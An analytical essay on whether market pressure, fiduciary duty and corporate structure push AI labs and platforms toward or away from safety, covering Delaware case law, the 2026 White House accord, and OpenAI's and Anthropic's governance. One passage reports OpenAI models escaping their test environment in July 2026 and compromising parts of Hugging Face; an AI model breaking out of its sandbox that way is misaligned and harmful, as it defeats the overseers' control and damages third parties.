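The race example from the previous section gives a rough idea of how much pressure this would take. In that example, a fast lab beat a careful one 80% of the time. Here that chance is a variable, *p*, while the market is still worth $100 billion and each fast lab still creates a 10% risk of disaster.

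- Against a careful rival, being careful is worth $50 billion and going fast is worth 0.9 × *p* × $100 billion. Care pays if *p* is below about 56%.
- Against a fast rival, being careful is worth 0.9 × (1 − *p*) × $100 billion and going fast is worth $40.5 billion. Care pays if *p* is below 55%.

So customers, staff and investors would have to favour careful labs strongly enough to cut the fast lab's chance of winning from 80% to under 55%. That is a large drop, but it is conceivable in a market where large companies choose suppliers slowly and strongly prefer predictable ones.

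Customers would also need to know which lab is more careful, which was hard to tell in August 2026. OpenAI paused some work days after Anthropic had argued, in a 186-page report, that Anthropic's own safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, praised OpenAI's pause as a possible guide for others. Anthropic may have been right about its safeguards, but customers comparing the two labs had to rely mostly on the labs' own descriptions. Labs in this position have good reason to copy a rival's published policy, but much less reason to copy expensive work that nobody outside the company will see.

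### The Trump administration's case for self-policing

Part of the Trump administration's argument in 2026 was that regulation would do harm. The best-known advocate of this argument was David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's AI and crypto czar and still advised him. In May the White House was close to issuing an order on advanced AI when Sacks called Trump to warn that it would slow innovation and hurt the US in its race with China, according to press reports relayed by CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster. Trump then backed off the order. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, noted that much of Trump's own movement favoured regulation.

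On 2 June Trump signed a softer order, which set up a voluntary system for companies to share certain advanced models with the government before release. Sacks called the cut in the review period from 90 days to 30 a "game changer" because labs could take part without delaying new models, according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) quotes him stressing that the order forbade a licensing regime. The following Monday he said that an "FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines, could make the US lose the AI race to China. Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* quotes him as saying, "We're only six to nine months ahead of China."

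By that estimate, a compulsory 90-day review would use up between a third and a half of the American lead, but only if a lab stopped work while it waited. A lab could keep building its next model during the review, so the lead would shrink by less.

Sacks has also charged that regulation protects incumbents. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture" strategy, in which a company frightens the public into supporting rules that suit it. If complying with a law costs $20 million, a lab with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.04% of it on compliance, while a start-up with $40 million spends half. Legislators can remove much of this problem by exempting small companies. And according to Kahn's account of the May order, some of the industry's richest men lobbied against regulation, which suggests they didn't expect it to protect them.

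When six AI and chip companies signed the White House accord in September, Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing" and Sacks said they were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, also quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang: "Safety is how trust is earned." Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed too, but called the accord only "a start". To show that self-policing would keep the public safe, Sacks needs Huang's premise that an unsafe company loses business, even if he is right that regulation is slow and favours big companies.

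### When the business case holds

Whether an unsafe company loses business depends on the harm. The pressures above work well when four conditions hold:

- People outside the company can see the harm.
- They can trace it to the company's product.
- Paying customers feel it, or a court makes the company pay in their place.
- The cost arrives soon enough to affect today's decisions.

The share of the harm that the company bears can be roughly estimated by scoring each condition from 0 to 100% and multiplying the scores. If each is 60%, the share is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13%, and the platform has just enough reason to buy its $50 million fix. If each is 50%, the share drops to about 6% and the platform refuses. A company can therefore be moderately exposed under every condition and still have too little reason to act. Delay alone can have this effect, because an executive who wants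 a 15% annual return treats a $100 million payout ten years away as a cost of about $25 million today.

| Harm | Visible? | Traceable? | Felt by paying customers? | Soon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Spam** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Fraud on users** | To the victim | Often | Yes on a marketplace, less so on a site funded by adverts | Within months |
| **Harm to teenagers** | Partly | With difficulty | Rarely | Often years later |
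| **Harm to non-users** | To the victim | Sometimes | No, unless a court steps in | Rarely |
| **Rare catastrophe** | Not beforehand | Probably | Yes, along with everyone else | No |

Spam immediately makes the product worse for everybody, and companies fight it without much prompting. Fraud on eBay is similar, but on a social network the fraudster may be buying adverts, and protecting other users would then lose the company that revenue.

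Harm to teenagers is harder to attribute to one product. If a girl who spends hours on Instagram sleeps badly and feels worse about herself, the cause could also be school, friends or other apps. The company's researchers may have the best chance of separating these causes, so the public relies on the company to investigate. Non-users depend almost entirely on courts, as the Minnesota contractor did.

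These placings are judgements and can change suddenly. Haugen's leak made some of Facebook's research on teenagers visible to Congress, but the harm itself stayed the same. If companies invest in safety for business reasons, their safety spending should follow publicity more closely than the severity of the harm.

### Robinson's objection to trial and error

Iterative deployment is meant to address the last row of the table by letting labs learn from small failures before a large one. David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI model launches before he resigned, doubts that it can. He wrote in an Atlantic essay in October 2026 that the approach, "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that their scale grows as the systems become more capable. He wants labs to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with enough redundancy and slow planning that one person's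 mistake can't cause a disaster. In three and a half years at OpenAI, he never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) reproduces the essay's main passages.

Robinson doesn't blame his colleagues, whom he calls smart and hard-working in a passage quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). He thinks they were too busy with the next launch to make large changes, and that stronger incentives have to come from outside the company. In a later interview, he argued for government regulation modeled on that of nuclear power or aviation, according to Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*.

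OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). The August pause and the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra support this claim. The company made a deeper argument in its July account of iterative deployment. Tests never match real use exactly, so any lab that deploys a model will encounter behaviour it didn't foresee, and it is better to discover that behaviour while few people have access. The aviation industry, Robinson's own example, learned a great deal from crashes, but it had independent investigators and a regulator that could ground the aircraft, and no single crash threatened more than the people on board and on the ground below.

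So the disagreement is about whether labs learn to prevent failures faster than the damage from each failure grows. Suppose better safeguards halve the number of failures each year while greater capability doubles the cost of each one. Ten failures at $10 million become five at $20 million, and the total stays at $100 million. If the cost of each failure triples instead, the total rises to $150 million, even though the lab has half as many incidents to report.

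Gradual release also depends on the first stage being small. It wasn't in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped their test environment during testing and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Limiting the number of customers doesn't prevent that kind of failure. OpenAI says it is now making significant changes to the security of its research and testing environments and monitoring models more closely during training.

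## Whether fiduciary duty requires directors to put profit before safety

According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales think it is a mistake to believe that the law obliges directors to maximise profit. They count this belief among the causes of amoral drift, a term they coined. Many directors seem to hold the belief, and a company's critics and defenders sometimes both use it to explain why the company turned down an expensive safety measure.

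Directors of an ordinary American company must aim at its long-term value for shareholders. But judges mostly let them decide what will produce that value, so directors can spend heavily on safety if they have a business reason. They must also keep the company within the law and make an honest effort to watch for serious dangers.

Most of the important cases come from Delaware, because most large American companies have chosen it as their legal home, and the law of a company's home state governs its directors' duties wherever its offices are. Public benefit corporations, such as Anthropic, follow a modified rule. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, a decision of Delaware's specialist business court, Laster (2024) distinguishes the standard of conduct, which is what directors ought to do, from the standard of review, which is the test a court applies when someone accuses them of not doing it. The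 standard of conduct is fairly demanding and the standard of review is usually lenient, so people who quote only one of them can reach opposite conclusions about the same law.

### Henry Ford's dividends

The popular claim usually rests on a Michigan court case that is more than a century old. In the year to July 1916, the Ford Motor Company made almost $60 million in profit, and it held about $54 million in cash and bonds. Henry Ford, who owned 58% of the shares, stopped the special dividends that had paid shareholders $41 million since 1911. He planned to double the factory, build an iron smelter and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360. He said he wanted to employ more men and "help them build up their lives and their homes".

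John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of Ford Motor Company, sued. In *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court reasoned that Ford could have sold 600,000 cars at the old price, so cutting the price by $80 would cost the company at least $48 million in a year. The judges wrote that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders", and that directors may choose the means to that end but may not replace it with another. The court upheld an order to pay the shareholders about $19 million.

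However, the court refused to stop the new factory and smelter, which the Dodges had attacked as part of the same philanthropic scheme. It wrote that "the judges are not business experts" and that companies often have to plan for a distant future. The court objected to a general plan to benefit mankind at the shareholders' expense, but not to incidental humanitarian spending, such as a hospital for employees. A company's safety budget seems much closer to the hospital than to a general plan of that kind.

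Ford may also have had better business reasons than he gave. Roe's article *Dodge v. Ford* (2021) argues that the company had a very profitable monopoly, needed cash for its enormous new River Rouge plant and paid high wages partly to keep unions out. Giving these reasons in court would have damaged Ford's reputation with workers and customers. If Roe is right, Ford lost on the dividend partly because he presented his motives as generous instead.

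### Craigslist's poison pill

Delaware's closest equivalent involves craigslist, a classified ads site that charged only for job ads in certain cities and apartment listings in New York. Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster, who owned most of the shares, ran it largely as a community service. eBay owned 28.4%. When eBay launched a rival site in 2007, the two men responded with several measures, including a rights plan, or "poison pill", which would dilute the holding of anyone who bought more than a set proportion of the company's shares. The plan made it impractical for eBay to sell its whole stake to a single buyer.

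The two men said they were protecting craigslist's public-service culture from whoever might control the company after they died. Chandler (2010), in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, cancelled the plan. He found that they had really wanted to punish eBay and had made no serious attempt to prove that the culture made money for shareholders. He admired their wish to serve the public, but noted that they had chosen a for-profit company and accepted millions of dollars from eBay. Directors of such a company, he wrote, have to promote its value for its shareholders.

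This case is better evidence for the popular claim than Ford's, because it is from Delaware and the directors lost on this point. But Chandler did not order craigslist to sell more adverts, and he applied a stricter test than usual because directors can use a poison pill to keep themselves in power. For ordinary decisions, he wrote, the court would not question a rational judgement that charity, higher wages or a particular corporate culture would eventually benefit shareholders.

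### The business judgment rule

Courts ordinarily review directors' decisions under the business judgment rule. A court presumes that directors acted properly if they had no personal stake in the decision, informed themselves about it and honestly believed that it served the company. It then upholds the decision if a rational person could have thought the same. The directors don't have to show that they were right. Many companies' charters also protect directors from paying damages for mere carelessness.

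The business judgment rule exists partly because judges are poor at running companies and partly because shareholders want directors to take risks. An investor who owns shares in many companies can absorb a failure at one of them, but directors who had to pay for every failed plan would avoid anything new.

*Nemec v. Shrader* (2010) shows how much discretion the rule leaves directors. A company that was about to sell one of its two businesses for around $700 a share first used a contractual right to buy back retired executives' shares for $162.46 each, which left the other shareholders $60 million better off. The Delaware Supreme Court found no breach of duty. Laster comments that the directors could just as lawfully have let the retirees keep their shares if they believed that current staff would notice the good treatment, work harder and stay longer. Directors could therefore deny the other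 shareholders a $60 million gain because of a plausible belief about morale, and a belief that users will stay on a safer platform is at least as plausible.

Directors can lose this protection by giving the wrong reason for a decision. *A Brief Response Regarding Stakeholder Governance* (2020), a memo from the law firm Skadden, warns that if a board misunderstands whom it serves, a court may make it prove that its decision was entirely fair to shareholders.

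Directors also have less room to put safety before profit when they sell the company for cash. In *Revlon* (1986), the directors of a cosmetics company favoured one bidder partly because he promised to support the value of notes that the company had issued. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they should have been seeking the best price for shareholders. While Revlon stayed independent, looking after its lenders might have helped it borrow later, but shareholders who were about to be bought out would gain nothing from that. Under the same rule, Twitter's directors, who sold the company to Elon Musk for cash in 2022, could not have accepted a lower bid from someone who promised to keep the safety teams.

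### The shareholder who owned everything else

In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg*, Meta shareholder James McRitchie tried to make externalities part of directors' fiduciary duty. He pointed out that most of Meta's public shareholders are institutions that own shares in hundreds of other companies. They lose if Meta makes money by damaging the rest of the economy.

McRitchie argued that Meta's directors owed their duties to shareholders as diversified investors, so they should reject a feature that would earn Meta money but cost those investors more through their other shares. For example, if a new feature earned Meta $1 billion but cost other listed companies $3 billion in sick employees and lost work, an index fund that owned 1% of every listed company would gain $10 million from its Meta shares and lose $30 million on the others. McRitchie's complaint relied on the documents that Frances Haugen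 leaked. It also contrasted the $5 billion that Meta's board said the company had spent on safety with the $44 billion it spent buying back its own shares in 2021.

Meta's directors replied that Delaware law required them to manage the company for the benefit of its shareholders as investors in Meta alone. Laster agreed and dismissed the case. He had to assume at that stage that McRitchie's factual claims were true, so he did not decide whether Instagram harms teenagers. Under his ruling, the directors should count the $1 billion and not the $3 billion. They may consider harm to outsiders, but only for its effect on Meta. Laster says they should consider it, because a company that becomes a "pariah" will not stay valuable for long.

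McRitchie also argued that Mark Zuckerberg's stake, worth about $67.6 billion, gave him a conflict of interest. Delaware courts, by contrast, presume that directors who own shares will look after the company better, since they gain when the other shareholders do. Corporate law puts shareholders' interests ahead of the public's, so owning shares aligns a director's interests with their legal duty. A director can therefore have no legal conflict of interest even when their financial interests conflict severely with the interests of teenagers on Instagram.

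There are good arguments against McRitchie's proposal. The law professors Marcel Kahan and Edward Rock, whom Laster quotes, note that someone who owns shares in every competitor would like them all to produce less and charge more. In the earlier example of two racing AI labs, an investor who owned equal shares of both would want them to be careful, because together they would then be worth $100 billion instead of $81 billion. The same investor would also want them to stop competing on price.

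Laster calls externalities "a serious concern" but thinks corporate law is the wrong tool for them. If Delaware imposed a stricter duty, companies that disliked it could reincorporate in another state. Investors who agree with McRitchie can write his rule into a company's charter. Otherwise the remedy is regulation, which directors have to obey.

### Breaking the law for profit

Suppose a company could earn $5 million by ignoring a safety regulation, with a 10% chance of a $10 million fine. The expected fine is $1 million, so the company would gain $4 million on average. Some law-and-economics scholars have argued that managers may treat such a fine as a price, and even that they should break the rule when doing so is profitable.

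In Delaware, directors who knowingly break the law for profit are disloyal, even if every shareholder would gain. The principle appears in a 2011 decision about Massey Energy, a coal company where a mine explosion had killed 29 people: "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." Laster writes that the view of law as a price might pass in an economics course but "gets an F" in one on Delaware corporate law. The business judgment rule does not protect directors who knowingly break the law.

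Under fiduciary duty, directors must therefore put safety before profit wherever a statute requires the safety measure. The duty protects safety much less where the harm is lawful, and section 230 leaves platforms free to host a lot of harmful material.

### The duty to pay attention

The oversight duty exists largely to stop directors from keeping themselves uninformed so that they never knowingly break the law. It dates from a 1996 case about Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid around $250 million after investigations into payments to doctors who referred patients to it. The judge, William Allen, approved a modest settlement of the shareholders' claims. He wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings them important information. The Delaware Supreme Court later confirmed that directors breach this duty if they make no real attempt to create such a system,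 or if they have one and consciously ignore its warnings.

Bad judgement is not enough for liability, so for two decades shareholders nearly always lost these cases. *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) showed that they could win. Blue Bell Creameries, which made only ice cream, caused a listeria outbreak in 2015 that killed three people. It had to recall all its products and lay off more than a third of its staff. According to the complaint, the board had no food safety committee, no regular discussion of food safety and no rule requiring managers to report problems to it. Managers had received several worrying test results, but the board's minutes did not mention them.

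The Delaware Supreme Court decided that Blue Bell's board needed its own way of monitoring food safety, which was "mission critical" for a company with one product that people eat. Blue Bell argued that it had followed food regulations and that managers had discussed operations with the board, but the court found this insufficient and let the case proceed. The parties later settled for $60 million.

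The 2021 Boeing decision applied this reasoning to a far larger company. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft had crashed within five months, killing 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board didn't regularly discuss it, and that after the first crash the directors treated it mainly as a public relations problem. The judge, Morgan Zurn, found that these allegations could support claims of both kinds of failure. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid. The money went to Boeing because directors owe the oversight duty to the company, so the passengers' families had to bring their own cases.

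The two decisions give platforms and AI labs a strong reason to put safety on the board's agenda. Alex Stamos recalled that Facebook's directors learned of the investigation into Russian accounts hours before the public did, which is the sort of gap that shareholders' lawyers now look for. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, which Laster cites, the same court held that officers have oversight duties comparable to those of directors. A head of safety who ranks as an officer may therefore have a legal duty to report serious warning signs to the chief executive or the board.

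But the oversight duty concerns whether the board monitors the company and considers what it learns. A board can receive a full report from its safety team every month, discuss it carefully and then reject every recommendation, as long as the result is lawful. The duty is also weakest for dangers that no law covers. In 2009 the court dismissed most of a case against Citigroup's directors over the bank's losses on risky mortgages, because failing to foresee a business risk is different from ignoring signs of illegal conduct. Blue Bell and Boeing were both subject to detailed safety regulations. A board that ignored a new, unregulated danger from an AI model would have a better defence, at least until lawmakers regulated it.

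### Strine against Stout

Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, has long argued that the popular claim is largely right about the duty's purpose. Directors must make shareholders' welfare "their sole end", he wrote in 2015, and may consider other interests only as a means to it. He thinks it is harmful to tell workers and consumers that directors already owe them something, because only shareholders can elect directors or sue them for neglecting their duty, and the message distracts from the laws that would protect workers and consumers. Strine also wrote the Blue Bell decision, so he plainly doesn't think that a duty to shareholders excuses a board from thinking about safety.

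Lynn Stout, a law professor at Cornell, argued in *The Shareholder Value Myth* (2012) that directors have no general legal duty to maximise shareholder value. She pointed out that no corporate statute imposes one, and that the famous sentence about Ford was a side remark by a court in another state. Courts almost never enforce such a duty outside a sale of the company. Stout also doubted that "shareholder value" is a single thing, since some shareholders plan to sell next week and others are saving for retirement. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* quotes her view that treating them all as greedy means imagining an investor who is "psychopathically indifferent to others' welfare".

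Other scholars have argued similarly. One, quoted in *Corporate Power is Corporate Purpose II* (Strine, 2017), calls Delaware law "agnostic and broadly permissive" and says that the state's Supreme Court has never required directors to maximise shareholders' wealth. Strine says he agrees with his opponents about what the law ought to be but not about what it is.

Strine is more convincing than Stout on the content of the duty. Chandler and Laster both state it much as he does, and although they sit below the Delaware Supreme Court, they rely on its decisions, such as *Revlon*. Stout could fairly reply that Newmark and Buckmaster lost under an unusually strict test, after mistreating a minority shareholder. She is closer to the truth about what the duty makes directors do from day to day, since no judge in any of these cases penalised directors for spending too much on making a product safe.

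Strine and Stout agree on more than the titles of their works suggest. Both accept that directors can give up profit this year for the sake of later years, and that the business judgment rule protects them when they do. Both wanted companies to treat outsiders better. Since leaving the bench, Strine has urged directors to use their discretion to respect everyone the company affects, as long as they also seek to benefit shareholders. They differ mostly about the remedy. Strine looked to regulation and new statutes, while Stout hoped directors would behave differently once they understood how much freedom they had.

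### Two safety decisions

In the earlier example, a platform that bore 10% of the harm would lose $10 million by buying the $50 million detection software. But nobody knows the exact share. Directors who put it at 15%, or who expect a safer service to attract another $10 million of business, can approve the purchase, and a court will not redo their calculations. They would be wise to take advice and record what they expect the company to gain.

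Directors of an AI lab have at least as much discretion, because nobody can measure the risk of an unprecedented disaster precisely enough to prove their estimate irrational. The $200 billion company in the earlier example rejected a $500 million fix because the chance of disaster was only 0.1%. If its directors put the chance at 0.25%, the fix would prevent an expected loss of $500 million, which covers its cost.

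The rule gives the same protection to directors who reject the software because they believe the share is 10%, unless a law requires the software or they have ignored signs of illegality. When an executive says that fiduciary duty prevented the purchase, the company therefore usually could have bought the software and chose not to.

Directors have less legal freedom to spend on safety when only outsiders benefit. US law now requires platforms to remove fake sex videos when the victim asks, but not to search for them. Suppose a platform's directors approve spending $50 million a year to search for such videos of people who have no account, only because they believe it is right. No advertiser has complained, and the directors record in the minutes that the company will never gain anything from the search. On the reasoning of Chandler and Laster, the directors have breached their duty, however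 much suffering the search prevents.

In practice, the directors' lawyers would ask whether the search might protect the company's reputation, help it recruit or make new regulation less likely. The decision is lawful if the directors honestly believe any of these things, and a court can test that belief by reading their emails and hearing them testify, as the owners of craigslist discovered. A shareholder would also have to think the case worth bringing, and $50 million was only about 0.1% of Meta's profit in 2021. The legal limit matters more for measures that would cost a company much of its revenue and bring it no believable benefit.

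### Pressures that don't depend on the law

Directors who understood all of this would still have reasons to put profit first, one of which is pay. According to McRitchie's complaint, Meta's pay schemes were based only on the company's financial performance and gave executives large grants of shares. Meta also required outside directors to own at least $750,000 of its stock. Delaware law doesn't require companies to pay people this way, but those who accept the shares lose money when a safety measure lowers the share price.

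Takeovers can also lead companies to put profit before safety, even when most shareholders care about safety. Suppose that a company's shares trade at $100, and a bidder who plans to abolish its safety team offers $110. Someone with 1,000 of the company's billion shares makes $10,000 by selling. Refusing would almost certainly not stop the takeover, so even a shareholder who dislikes the plan has little reason to refuse. Hart and Zingales argue that directors who foresee this will cut the safety team themselves, to keep the share price high and the bidder away. Shareholders can also vote directors out, which puts similar pressure on a board whose safety spending has lowered the share price.

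These pressures vary widely between companies. When McRitchie sued, Zuckerberg owned 13.6% of Meta's equity but controlled a majority of the votes, so nobody could buy the company without his consent and other shareholders could not vote him out. Fear of a takeover or a lost election therefore cannot explain why Meta turned down a safety measure, but concern for his own wealth might, since a 1% fall in Meta's share price would have cost him about $676 million.

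## Whether a company's legal structure can protect its safety mission

A founder who foresees these pressures can try to structure the company to avoid them. Hart and Zingales suggest writing social commitments into the charter, giving the founder's shares extra votes, or setting up a board like a charity's, which shareholders cannot replace. The idea follows from their account of takeovers, in which a founder with most of the votes, unlike a small shareholder, decides the outcome and has to take responsibility for it.

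OpenAI and Anthropic have combined several of these designs, all of which take power away from ordinary shareholders. Moving that power makes a company safer only if the people who receive it care more about safety than shareholders do and are able to use their power.

### What a public benefit duty adds

Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation must weigh shareholders' profit alongside other interests, including a public benefit named in the company's charter. The public benefit in Anthropic's charter is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity in the long term.

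This gives them some freedom that ordinary directors lack. For example, a platform's board could pay to search for fake sex videos of people without accounts simply because that helps the victims. It could also turn down the highest bid for the company because it distrusted the bidder. The law professor Stavros Gadinis points out in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that Twitter's directors did not have that option with Elon Musk.

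But the law doesn't fix how much weight directors must give outsiders. In the earlier example, the $50 million detection software cost the platform a net $10 million and saved outsiders $360 million. A director who gives outsiders' losses 3% of the weight of shareholders' losses will buy it. If the software cost $200 million, the weight would have to be about 45%. The business judgment rule covers this balancing too, so a court will accept almost any weight that directors choose honestly.

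Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and in a listed company they need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth. According to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026), buyers paid $83 a share in Anthropic's public offering, and at that price $2 million buys about 24,000 shares. A pension fund could easily qualify, but if it won, the company would spend some of the fund's money on other people. A family whose child a chatbot harmed can sue over the injury under ordinary law, but cannot ask a court to make the directors take safety more seriously. Excluding outsiders has a practical purpose, because if everyone an AI lab affects could sue over the balance, one group might demand a model's release while another demanded its withdrawal.

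*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* reports that scholars have called this legal form nearly redundant, because ordinary directors can already help outsiders whenever they can give a business reason. The form mainly protects directors who want to put safety first and does very little to make others do so.

### OpenAI's capped profits

OpenAI's original structure was much stricter. It started in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders, and its directors owed their duties to its charitable purpose. When it needed more money than donors would give, it created for-profit subsidiaries and sold stakes in them, but the nonprofit's board stayed in charge. OpenAI advised investors to treat their investment as something like a donation and capped their profits at up to 100 times what they put in. It also promised that they would not profit from licences for artificial general intelligence, which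 it defined as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

A cap on investors' returns makes gambling less attractive to them. Suppose a cautious plan is certain to return 60 times their money, while a reckless one has a 50% chance of returning 300 times and a 50% chance of returning nothing. Without a cap, the reckless plan returns 150 times their money on average, so they prefer it. With a cap of 100 times their money, it returns only 50 times on average, so they prefer the cautious plan.

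The cap has no effect on plans whose returns stay below it. Microsoft invested $13 billion, so a cap of 100 times its investment would be $1.3 trillion. OpenAI would have had to become one of the most valuable companies in the world before the cap reduced Microsoft's returns.

The law also limits who can sue over a nonprofit's directors' duties, usually to the directors themselves and the state attorney general, and Delaware does not extend that right to donors. Elon Musk, an early funder, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2024, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit's mission by commercialising its technology with Microsoft. Musk owned a rival AI company by then, so the public had little reason to rely on him to represent its interests.

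### Altman's dismissal and return

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, trace what happened next:

1. On 18 November, sources told reporters that the board wanted Altman back because of pressure from investors and employees.
2. On 19 November the board appointed a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, instead.
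3. On 20 November Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. Microsoft had promised jobs for everyone.
4. On 22 November Altman returned, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left.

No court or shareholder vote reversed the dismissal. The directors had full legal authority over the company, but nearly all its staff were about to leave.

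*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses the term "superstakeholders" for people like OpenAI's employees and companies like Microsoft. They own large stakes in a company's future profits and supply something it can't do without. A shareholder who dislikes a decision can sell or sue, but neither would stop OpenAI from working. Its employees could stop it by leaving, and Microsoft, which ran its servers, could stop it by cutting off access. Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft did that.

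OpenAI's employees had a lot of money at stake. Investors were preparing to buy some of their shares in a sale that closed in February 2024 and valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier. During the crisis, some investors pulled out of buying staff shares and considered valuing the company's equity at zero.

Hart and Zingales expected dispersed shareholders to cause amoral drift after a company goes public. OpenAI was private and its board answered to no shareholders, so if the superstakeholder theory is right, its founders had protected it from the wrong people. On this theory, the problem is hard to avoid because a start-up cannot afford to pay scarce engineers and suppliers entirely in cash. It pays them partly in shares, which gives the people it most depends on a reason to want profit.

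The crisis is strong evidence that legal control can fail when staff and a main supplier both oppose it, but weaker evidence that money was the reason. The employees' letter accused the directors of incompetence and rejected the claim that OpenAI was neglecting safety in its hurry. Staff at a charity with no shares might also revolt if the board sacked a popular leader and barely explained why. The board also did not dismiss Altman over a particular dangerous product. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said the board had wanted to make OpenAI better able to achieve its mission.

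### OpenAI's agreement with the attorneys general

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would own a significant stake. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is registered, and California, where it is based, could challenge the plan because a charity controlled the business. After talks with both, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control. It completed the restructuring that October and abolished its profit caps. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, and Microsoft held about 27%.

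The attorneys general agreed not to object on several conditions:

- The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can demand safeguards or stop a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
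- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

The second condition goes well beyond ordinary public benefit law because it bars directors from considering profit at all on safety matters, rather than letting them balance it against other interests. Its effect therefore depends heavily on what counts as a safety matter. Stopping the release of a model that helps hackers clearly counts. Managers could more easily present the design of a chatbot that lonely teenagers use for hours as a product decision, and directors could then weigh profit as usual.

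The overlap between the two boards is a bigger weakness. When the company restructured, nearly all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so the people meant to hold the company to its mission were also responsible for its commercial success. The main exception was the safety committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, who sat only on the Foundation's board.

Still, the conditions give public officials a role that public benefit law does not. The attorneys general don't own shares and can act for people who have never used ChatGPT. But they have many other duties and depend on OpenAI for much of what they know about its models.

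Fan and Nguyen want the law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI start-up. This would make it harder for directors to claim ignorance, but a committee that can only advise the board leaves decisions with the same people.

### Anthropic's trust and founders' share

Anthropic's founders gave the choice of directors to a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the company's legal advisers, explains that the company wanted a structure that would commit it to safety while still letting investors profit. The trust has five seats. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so investors have no say in choosing them.

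In October 2026 Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it had to file first, divides the votes between five kinds of share:

- The trust's single Class T share elects a majority of the board.
- The founders' single Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.
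- Members of the public buy Class A shares, which carry the other 49.9%.
- Class N shares, which belong mainly to business partners, have almost no voting rights.
- Employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which vote only on certain limited matters.

*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company warned buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes. The founders' share lapses once their holding company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so shareholders who wanted to take it over would have to wait years.

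The founders' extra votes were new in 2026. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* describes them as a way to insulate the founders from outside shareholders. The founders also keep their votes as they give away their shares. Lichtenberg's figures imply that the seven founders own about a tenth of the company. Each has pledged to donate 80% of their stake, which would leave the group with about 2% of the shares and 50.1% of the vote. At the offer price, a 1% fall in the share price would cost each founder about $200 million before the donations and $40 million after them. Giving shares away therefore reduces the founders' own conflict of interest, though $40 million is still a large loss.

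### How much power the trust has

The trust's power depends on the trustees using it. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the board had seven seats in early October 2026. The trust could fill four of them, but one of the four was empty. Until the trustees filled it, their three directors could not outvote the other three, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

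*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* cites a statement by Anthropic's legal advisers that a supermajority of shareholders can amend the trust and its powers, as a "failsafe" against the trustees. The company's charter contains no such provision, so loops concludes that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic has not published. Mowshowitz (2026) adds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust.

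The failsafe has a reasonable purpose, because five people who choose their own successors could become incompetent or obsessed with a bad idea. But it gives the final decision to the groups that *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* warns about most. If the trustees blocked a launch that would double the share price, they would depend on the restraint of the people who owned those shares.

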